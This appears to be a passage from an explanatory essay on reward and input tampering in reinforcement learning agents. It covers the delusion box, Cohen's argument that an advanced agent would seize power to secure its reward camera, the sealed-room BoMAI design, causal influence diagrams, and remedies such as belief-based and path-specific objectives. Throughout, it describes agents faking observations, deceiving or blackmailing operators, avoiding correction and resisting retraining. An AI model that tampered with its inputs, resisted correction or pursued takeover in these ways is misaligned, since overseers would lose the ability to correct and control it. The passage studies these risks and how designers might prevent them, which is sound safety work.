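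The utility function in this example depends on a single number that the agent can set itself, which is a very local goal in Shimi's terms. Yet the agent has reason to deal with anything in the outside world that might alter its program, however far away. The second condition matters because an agent that had to block its real observations to fake its reward couldn't watch for threats. Ring and Orseau point out that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have this problem. Their boxes must replace the real observations, so the agents must choose between deluding themselves and seeing information they may need to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state and only then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

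The first condition is just as important. If the replacement program also set the box to 1, the original agent would lose no reward by being replaced and would have no reason to protect itself. The agent has reason to protect whatever keeps the number high, which in this model happens to be its own program.

A survival agent also doesn't necessarily act boldly. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent must also protect its program, since a simpleton learns nothing, but it doesn't reduce to a survival agent because staying intact isn't enough to keep it learning.

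Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, though they give proofs where they can. The survival result applies to an agent that already knows how its world works. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour in the limit, but they don't prove it.

### A magic box that is always right

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent is already confident it can rewrite its inputs. Cohen and colleagues ask how an agent would come to consider that possibility, and what it would do next. Michael Cohen explains their argument at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

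The argument begins by assuming that we can measure what we want. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be, and is never wrong. We point a camera at the screen, a program reads the number in the image, and an artificial agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

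Two hypotheses explain everything it has seen so far:

- In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's own computation.) If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so ordinary experience can't separate the two models, just as it couldn't separate the apricot from the button. There are other models of this kind, such as one where the reward equals the number sent down the wire.

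The agent can distinguish between the distal and proximal models by experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a piece of paper with 1.0 written on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1.0. The agent receives 1.0, which refutes the distal model.

The experiment could only have this result, because a reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and an agent that interferes with the channel receives whatever the channel then delivers. Observations can therefore refute the designers' intended hypothesis about what is rewarded, but not the hypothesis that the reward is the signal itself. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an agent being unable to separate the message from what it refers to.

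Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem. In his example, the designers specify the reward perfectly, but the agent interferes with how that reward reaches it.

### Six assumptions

The argument applies only to very advanced agents. In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions that lead to its conclusion.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well it must quickly guess what scores points, test the guess, and then exploit it.
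2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he had to do so on purpose.
3. It doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that would separate the two are cheap.
5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward against everyone else.
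6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second, third and fourth depend on the agent's horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1.0, and the agent loses 1.0 of reward by running a test. If the agent gives the proximal model a 10% chance, the expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for each remaining step, which makes up for the lost reward after 25 steps. An agent with a horizon of five steps would not run the test. With 10,000 steps left, even a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify it, but a one-in-a-million chance would not.

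Cohen thinks a chess program is in this last position. For such a program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game. The program would spend no time on the difference between these hypotheses, and it would struggle to find pawn moves that could test it. But once an agent's work requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and people, the proximal model adds little complexity.

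Later work gives the first assumption some support. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. Better performance and more complex goals require a more accurate model. The theorem covers only deterministic agents that can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, which brings the result closer to an agent that sees the world through a camera. Neither theorem establishes that the agent has hypotheses about its reward, but they make it likely that a capable agent has a world model from which it could form such hypotheses.

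One of the interviewers suggested attacking the third assumption by having the designers cover the camera themselves a few times during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit the evidence with a small change: the reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button. But each such trick makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and he would like researchers to try to make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

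### Securing the camera

A piece of paper in front of a camera harms nobody. The danger comes from what the agent would do to keep it there.

An agent that has settled on the proximal model and counts rewards over a very long future does best by maximizing the probability that the camera sees a 1 at every later step. People would object to the piece of paper and switch the agent off, so a plan that stops at the paper earns little in the long run. A more direct plan, such as rewriting the memory cell that stores the reward, has the same problem. Cohen's interviewers thought this would be easier than taking over the world and so would happen first. He answered that the agent would still face being shut down the next day, so it would also need to secure the computer.

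The agent also never reaches a point where its reward is safe enough. In Cohen's example, an agent that could raise its chance of perfect reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would do so, because nothing in its objective weighs against doing so. In their summary for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that could damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to reduce such risks a little further. People also need energy, for example to grow food, and under the sixth assumption they would lose the competition for it.

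One of the interviewers asked which part of the argument makes the agent dangerous, since even an agent that believed the distal model might seize power to stop anyone interfering with the magic box. Cohen accepted that it might, but said that such an agent would be using its power to make the world better, since by assumption that is what the box measures. He then gave the example of a person who types a number into a computer to report how satisfied they are. An agent that believed its reward came from the person's actual satisfaction would have to consider that the person might not like it taking over the world, while an agent that believed its reward came from the typed number would not. The danger therefore requires both that the agent attributes its reward to something it can capture and that it has some way to gain enough power to keep control of it.

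Cohen thinks using other AI systems as guards doesn't help much. If the guards also maximize reward, a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He also expects two equally matched agents to cooperate, since one system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards.

The argument's conclusion is only as likely as its assumptions. It relies heavily on the fifth, which depends on facts about the world that no theory of agents can establish. The claim that the agent would use all available energy also requires that the agent value the distant future almost as much as the present and that its objective include no cost for effort. Cohen considers the outcome likely in practice, although he thinks agents this advanced could be another 80 years away.

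The argument is also a reason not to be too reassured when a system behaves well. Cohen expects that an agent unable to take over would be switched off if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. A weaker agent could therefore do its job as intended even if it had the same objective as a dangerous one.

Cohen and colleagues consider five ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. Designers could limit the agent's horizon, train it to imitate people, have it infer people's goals from their behaviour, or make it averse to risk. The fifth approach, quantilization, has the agent pick at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. In Cohen's own work, a risk-averse agent keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. He has worked out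 the short-horizon approach in the most detail.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent works in episodes of a fixed number of steps and chooses its actions to maximize reward within the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all the remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that episode are final, so taking over the world would come too late to increase them.

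A short horizon on its own would give weaker protection. Cohen says in the interview that an agent maximizing reward over the next hour might break the clock within an hour and a half, so that the signal to stop never comes. In the sealed room, the episode instead ends when the door opens. An agent with a short horizon can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because the horizon only limits which rewards it tries to maximize.

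BoMAI needs a way to learn good behaviour, so a second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely this is.

The room doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent has to learn how its world works and might learn the wrong thing. It could suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the data, as in the example of the magic box and the camera. If the agent acts on the first hypothesis, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory.

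Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the agent's prior. Each candidate model of the world gets a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, for predicting what happens during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks how the agent's text changes the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells divide the weight by about a thousand, and with β = 1/10, they divide it by ten billion.

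They prove that as the episodes continue, the mentor's involvement falls to zero, the agent's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's actions and its own, and in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They also prove a safety result. They call a model of the world benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onward approaches 1.

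The ability results require that the true world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the candidates that the agent considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many others. The safety result also needs the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. Finally, somebody has to build a room that lets no information out and make sure that nobody has altered the computer.

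To support the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a sign that researchers could test the assumption. The claim is modest because the assumption concerns near-perfect models of the world.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it does not cover the first thousand episodes. For that period, Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons for optimism. They expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

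*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, lists the objections from readers that won prizes. Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for pointing out that a short program could simulate aliens who accurately predict the agent's observations. Because the prior favours simple models, such a program might become the agent's model of the world. If the aliens could use this to steer the agent before its model became benign, the early episodes might be dangerous despite the theorem.

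Paul Christiano won a prize for objecting that BoMAI's answers might look good to a person without being good. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They think trial and error could fix this, since a failed episode wouldn't be a catastrophe. They are more concerned about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But the agent could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

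### Whether trained agents pursue reward

All the agents discussed so far maximize reward by definition. In 2022, Alex Turner challenged the inference that trained agents do the same, arguing that reward is not their optimization target.

Turner was mainly considering methods that adjust a neural network directly after it receives reward, which strengthens whatever computations led up to the reward. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later model the button well enough to predict that pressing it would train the robot to press the button more and collect less rubbish. A robot that aims to get rubbish collected would therefore have a reason not to press the button.

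Turner disputes the common argument that training should eventually produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for agents with high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly don't try to maximize it.

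Turner also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which show that certain learning methods find the policy with the most reward. Those theorems hold only if the agent tries everything. Applied to people, they would imply that anyone would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But people can decline to try the drug, and Turner argues that a sensible agent can likewise decline to explore the button. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think real training methods approach AIXI as they improve.

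Cohen gave several answers when the hosts of Hear This Idea put this objection to him. He suggested setting aside the word "reward". An agent that must succeed in one unfamiliar game after another has to treat some of its observations, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with those observations. Likewise, a chatbot might come to pursue hearing "perfect, that's great" from its user, which would give it a reason to tamper with the microphone.

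He also doubted that an agent could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He would describe the agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one convinced that its reward comes from winning. In his terms, Turner's robot violates the third assumption, which he thought would require an enormous built-in bias in favour of the designers' hypothesis. He considered evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and learns only from real events. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough for evolution to change human behaviour in response. A training program with a good model of the world could generate such situations artificially and adjust the agent to do well in them.

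The last answer is a prediction about future training methods and could be wrong. Cohen's point about unfamiliar games is stronger, but it applies only to agents that have to keep learning their goal while in use. *Two notions of a goal*, a response to Turner, separates the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes those states during learning. If training stops before the agent goes into use, the measure of success no longer changes what the agent pursues. If the agent keeps learning, as people do, the measure continues to shape its goals while it acts. Turner's description fits a robot that learned to collect rubbish and then stopped learning well, but a robot that receives reward throughout its working life, like the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, has many more chances to come across the button.

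Turner agrees that if a robot accidentally hits the button early in training, the reward would make it more likely to do so again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that even an AI that doesn't pursue reward would probably want control over the button, to stop anyone from changing its goals in ways it wouldn't accept.

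Whether an agent optimizes for reward may depend on the training method. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about this dispute, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. A method that searches possible futures for the highest predicted reward is much closer to AIXI than a network that has learned habits is.

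Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that pursuit of reward would need to develop early in training, before a system had any concept of reward. But language models have already learned about reward from text by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a system, given a clear choice between a higher reward signal and a completed task, chose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without its trainers having told it to maximize reward. The system would have to interfere with the signal itself, not just complete the task in an unintended way.

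## Causal diagrams that show what a sensor-based reward gives reason to control

Turner and Cohen disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue reward. Whoever is right, a designer can ask which parts of the world an agent would have reason to control if it did act to raise its reward. The models of ideal agents show this for a few artificial set-ups, such as the delusion box. Causal influence diagrams show part of the answer for any system whose causes and effects the designer can draw.

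### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines them with the causal models that statisticians use to predict what a system trained to maximize an objective would have reason to do.

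The diagram has three kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is something the agent chooses.
- A chance node, drawn as a circle, is any other variable, such as the state of a floor.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number the agent wants to be high. If there are several, the agent maximizes their expected sum.

A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time, such as the floor, appears once for each step (the floor at hour 1, the floor at hour 2, and so on). The diagram does not show how strongly one variable affects another, so the designer has to supply those numbers separately.

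Influencing a variable X is an instrumental goal if the agent can influence X and doing so raises its reward. This is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to X and on to a utility node. If no path leads from a decision to X, the agent can't change X, and if none leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect the reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues make this exact for diagrams with a single decision. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let X_d be the value that X would have had if the agent had decided d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy and given what the agent knows when it decides,

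E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. In the invented cleaning example, suppose the robot cleans the room, but the lens is in the condition it would have been in if the robot had put up the photograph. The reading is then 1.0 instead of 0.9, so the robot's influence over the lens matters to its reward. A long task involves many decisions, but one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or assume fixed policies for the later steps.

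They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through X to a utility node. Given such a path, some set of numbers will always produce the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. Suppose the robot can dim a lamp, and the program corrects for brightness so well that the robot's score never changes. The diagram contains a path from the robot through the lamp and the picture to the reward, yet the robot gains nothing by dimming the lamp. Everitt and colleagues, who apply the rule to reward tampering, therefore say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists.

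The result also depends on whether the designer drew an arrow for every direct causal effect. Leaving one out amounts to assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and if that assumption is false, any reassurance based on it is false too.

If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker. Changing the step count or the tracker's firmware would help the agent only by improving its information, while changing the person's physical activity would raise its utility directly. If the designers rewarded the recorded steps instead, as in Byrnes's example of the paint shaker, the step count would lie on a direct path to the reward and the agent could gain from a false count.

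### The robot's paths through the room, the corridor and the lens

With the corridor in view, the cleaning robot's diagram includes these paths:

- action → room floor → picture → reward
- action → corridor floor → picture → reward
- action → people in the corridor → corridor floor → picture → reward
- action → lens → picture → reward

To apply the rule, one checks both halves of the path for each variable.

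| Variable | Can the robot change it? | Does it affect the reading? | Can influencing it be an instrumental goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corridor floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People in the corridor | Yes, by closing it | Yes, through the dirt they bring | Yes |
| Lens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caretaker | Only if the robot can reach or deceive them | Yes | Only if the robot can reach or deceive them |
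| Sunlight | No | Yes | No |
| Floor of a cupboard outside the picture | Yes | No | No |

The robot would benefit from controlling the sunlight but can't, and it can change the cupboard floor but has no reason to. It may still fill the cupboard with dirt while cleaning the room. The rule covers what an agent has reason to bring about and leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy would cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a matching result about intention, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path from its decision to its utility passes through that outcome.

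Cropping the picture to the room deletes the arrow from the corridor floor to the picture. This removes two of the four paths, because the people in the corridor affected the picture only through the dirt on that floor. If somebody instead turns the camera so that the picture also includes the front step, the diagram gains an arrow from the step to the picture, which adds a path for every causal chain from the robot's actions to the step. Even this small addition to the picture may give the robot reason to control the front door, the people delivering parcels and the neighbour's gate.

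A longer horizon also adds paths. The photograph takes three hours to put up, so a diagram for a one-hour horizon has no path through the lens to the robot's reward, but a diagram for four hours does. Even so, the best four-hour plan leaves the lens alone and closes the corridor, which earns 3.8 instead of 3.7. The diagram doesn't show which plan earns more, so a designer also has to calculate the rewards.

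Everitt, Carey and colleagues accept that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, but it can be used before anyone knows the numbers. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may have reason to change those opinions, perhaps because an emotional user is easier to predict. They propose replacing actual clicks in the reward with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward, but the system still has reason to choose posts that the user would like. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If it were trained on people who had already read the system's earlier posts, changes in opinion would affect the reward again.

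### Input tampering as a change in a parameter

The path through the lens differs from the path through the floor, although both end at the same picture. Everitt and colleagues express the difference by writing the observation at time t as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

S_t contains the features of the world that matter to the task, along with anything else that Θ_t leaves out. The parameter Θ_t (theta) describes how those features appear in the observation O_t. The reward is computed from O_t. The designers intend Θ_t to stay within a certain range, and the agent tampers with its input when it moves Θ_t outside that range.

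For the cleaning robot, S_t includes r and c, the fractions of the room and the corridor that are clean. If we treat the picture and the scoring program as one step, a clear lens corresponds to a value of Θ for which the reading is 0.8r + 0.2c. With the photograph in place, Θ has a value for which the reading is 1.0 regardless of r and c. Dusk may darken the picture slightly and shift the reading, and sensible designers would include that in the range.

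Everitt and colleagues suggest, somewhat loosely, that we can tell the two cases apart by considering what would happen to the observation if someone changed a feature that matters to the task. For example, a person could spill dirt on the room floor and watch the reading. The relation holds if the reading falls roughly as expected, but something has broken it if the reading stays at 1.0.

Their own example is a small grid world in which an agent moves from tile to tile and can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles up and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest observation of the goal area. Two other tiles change what the agent sees. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to the view of one of the four tiles, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The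 fakes are like pictures taped to part of a camera lens, so they move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

An agent that maximizes the observed reward fills all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. It never has to push a real diamond. The causal path runs from its action to Θ, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

### Why the corridor doesn't count as tampering

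When the robot closes and cleans the corridor, it changes c but not Θ. The reading still equals 0.8r + 0.2c, so dirt spilled on either floor would lower it by the usual amount. The robot has acted through S_t to reach a state that the scoring program rates too highly. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as one kind of gaming, and point out that an agent can also game a reward by visiting such states without changing how its observations represent the world.

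The robot still wouldn't be tampering even if we stretched the definition. If the designers care only about the room, they might put the corridor's cleanliness into Θ, as something that shifts how the room shows up in the reading. But the corridor is sometimes clean and sometimes dirty on any ordinary day, so both conditions would lie inside a reasonable intended range.

### When the agent needs the same sensor

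In the grid world, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation. The diagram therefore contains a second set of paths, from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards. These paths give the agent a reason to keep its observations informative, which deters the robot from covering a camera it also steers by. These paths disappear if the reward function has its own sensor.

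The deterrent is only partial because information is useful to the agent only while its later rewards depend on acting well. Suppose the cleaning robot steers by the ceiling camera and has covered it with the photograph. The reading is now 1.0 wherever the robot drives, so steering badly does not reduce its reward, and it needs to see only if something might remove the photograph. In the grid, an agent that remembers the way to the goal area can walk there without a clear view.

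### Rewards that depend on the whole record

Scoring only the latest observation causes the problem, so one remedy is to score the entire history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed rule for acting reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward that avoids input tampering. The history includes every action the agent has taken, so the reward function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. In the grid, such a function would reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops.

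They concede that this is probably impractical, since anyone who can write down the right moves can program them directly. A useful reward function would recognize when the task is finished and leave the agent to search for good ways to finish it. Recognizing this is difficult if the agent can affect how the task appears in the record. In a world that is partly random or unknown, the observations also have to carry some information about the task. The rule that scored two successive pictures in the room with the rug was a small history-based reward, and it worked because the designers already knew about the rug.

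*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) uses the term "observation-utility maximizers" for agents that maximize a function of their history. The paper starts from the claim that an agent built to maximize rewards has a goal that doesn't match human goals. A reward-maximizing agent predicts the reward it will receive and prefers actions that make it large, whatever produces it. An observation-utility maximizer applies its own current utility function to each future it predicts, so if it considers rewiring its reward channel, the larger reward signal adds no value to that future. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that a reward-maximizing agent works against each of the many strategies one can try to stop it from wireheading, but that the problem vanishes with observation-utility agents.

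A fixed utility function removes the reason to tamper with the reward signal, but it can leave a reason to tamper with observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function and still keeps using the delusion box, because the function depends only on observations and a faked observation satisfies it. To remove the reason to tamper with a camera, the function must also distinguish histories in which the agent covered the camera and give them a low score.

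*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says the main drawback of giving an agent its own utility function is that somebody still has to write it. Dewey proposes letting the agent learn the function instead. The agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as its history grows. According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent chooses an action by going through every possible future history, calculating how probable each candidate would be if that history came about, and taking the action with the highest expected utility.

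The post mentions a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone thinks there is a 70% chance you want it at work and a 30% chance you want it at home. A delivery to the right place is worth 1, and a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. Flying straight to your workplace then has an expected utility of 0.7. If the drone can instead wait for a message from which it will learn the right place, and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, waiting has an expected utility of 0.9. So the drone has a reason to find out what you want, as its designers hoped.

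Now suppose the drone can also write the message. If its rule for revising probabilities treats any message that reads "at work" as proof, the drone will send itself one and fly to the office, because doing so has an expected utility of 1. A better rule would give no weight to a message the drone had written, but the designers have to supply that rule. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn it from data because it never observes the reward the designers intended. A common choice is to assume that the person acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal, but this assumption doesn't describe messages that somebody has tampered with.

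Demski and Garrabrant warn that even an agent that has correctly located what is valuable in what humans want might be motivated to change what they want, for example by giving them a drug, so that they become easier to satisfy. Gathering information can also be harmful. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent forcefully interrogates the user to learn their preferences faster.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's model of the world

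*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes basing the score on the agent's model of its environment instead. The agent first learns this model from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the things in it. Everitt and colleagues later treated this as a belief-based reward. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he judges their happiness from his mental model rather than from anything he sees at that moment. He can also watch a film without being misled, because what he sees updates his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one.

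Since the agent can't be sure what state the world is in, it averages. If h is its history, q the model it has learned, and z a possible history of the model's internal states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over all possible z. A faked observation enters this formula only as evidence about z. If the agent's model includes the fact that the agent produced the observation itself, the observation is no evidence at all.

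Hibbard works through two examples. In the simpler one, the environment has a hidden switch that is either on or off. It keeps its position for four steps, after which chance sets it again. The agent gets 1 point whenever its last action matches the switch's current position, and it can overwrite its view of the switch at any time. An agent that keeps watching can predict three steps in every four and has to guess the fourth, so its average is

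(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

An agent that overwrites its view loses the information it needs, so it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It gains nothing from faking the view, because no points depend on it.

In the other example, the agent has to track a variable that it can't see. Three hidden variables run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step, and the agent sees only two of them. It learns by experiment that the cycle continues outside its view. When it overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle is usually at the point it would have reached without the interruption, so something other than the observations must be storing its position. A cleaning robot could similarly learn that putting a photograph over its lens doesn't clean the floor, because the dirt is still there when it takes the photograph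 down.

The chance disturbances matter to the argument because, in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned its model would no longer need to observe. Hibbard notes that observing would then have no extra value under the agent's utility function. The agent would also have no reason to fake its observations.

Hibbard says he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. One drawback he identifies is that the designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they must describe what they care about and hope the description matches something in it. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health among the structures it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The agent also does better when it can estimate the state of the world accurately,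 so it may have a reason to increase its ability to observe. For example, a belief-based robot wouldn't cover the ceiling camera, but it might try to put cameras in every room.

Belief-based reward helps with some over-broad readings. Designers can't split a thermometer's reading by source, but a good model of the house would represent the radiator, the oven and the sun separately, so they could base the reward on the air in the living room alone. They still have to choose which beliefs to reward, because if they score the robot's beliefs about both floors with the old weights, 0.8 for the room and 0.2 for the corridor, the robot closes the corridor as before.

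Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based reward solves input tampering only if the reward function can correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. Otherwise the agent may find beliefs that the function scores incorrectly. This is similar to the SmartVault problem, where the predictor has information about the diamond and the owners need a reporter that translates it.

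The beliefs have to contain the answer. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the real diamonds only if they could affect some future observation. In the grid they can, because the agent starts with a clear view and can always clear it again. If a photograph covered a camera forever and the agent had no other sensors, predicting the camera's image would require no information about the floor.

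*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard's later book, addresses the corruption of the people who supply the values. In his scheme, a simulated person from one point in the agent's model explores a predicted world at another point and gives it a value between 0 and 1. The designers would have to trust the model of that person.

### Planning for changes to oneself, or ignoring them

An agent that keeps learning will change its model, which can reverse the effect of a belief-based reward. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number as the probability of state 1 would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though nothing in the world has changed.

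How the agent responds depends on how it plans. An agent that plans for changes to its model foresees that it would pursue something different with a new model. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to keep its present model, or to ensure that any new model comes with a matching reward function. This could lead it to resist further training. In the diagram, the path runs from the agent's present action to its future model, then to its future action, and then to the reward as the agent currently evaluates it.

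An agent that ignores such changes to its model plans as if its present model would choose all its future actions. No path in the causal diagram then leads from the future model to the reward the agent is maximizing, so the agent has no reason to protect or alter that model. Everitt and colleagues show this under the assumptions that the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

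The same choice arises when the agent can alter its reward function. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent judges predicted futures by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. In another version of the grid, the reward program at first rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it when the agent passes by. The agent can also reach tiles that change the program.

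| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor alters the program, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

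The agent in the second row has protected a mistake. The better design depends on whether the designers care more about protecting the program from accidents or about being able to correct it. The guarantee for the third agent also requires its reward function to be private, because if others could read the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent was inclined to cooperate.

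A history-based reward gives no general protection against this kind of tampering, because the original reward function can't penalize the agent after a new function has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining remedies, such as using a belief-based reward with an agent that ignores changes to its reward function and its model.

### Removing chosen paths from the objective

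In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose changing the training objective when designers can identify a variable that the agent shouldn't use as a means. The new objective doesn't count effects that pass through that variable, so the agent has no reason to control it, even though the causal path through it still exists.

They call such a variable delicate. It is hard to write a good reward for it, and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, because it may be wrong to rank them at all. The hardware that computes the reward is another, since an altered program might no longer penalize the agent for altering it.

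The method compares an action a with a default action ā. In a simulation, the effects of switching from ā to a spread only along the permitted arrows, while the delicate variables Z take the values they would have had under ā. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, the agent maximizes

its return from a, with Z as it would have been under ā

We can take standing still as the cleaning robot's default, which leaves the lens clear and the corridor half clean. We can then treat each four-hour plan as a single decision and rescore the earlier plans.

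| Plan | Reading as the camera gives it | Lens held at its default | Lens and corridor held at their defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
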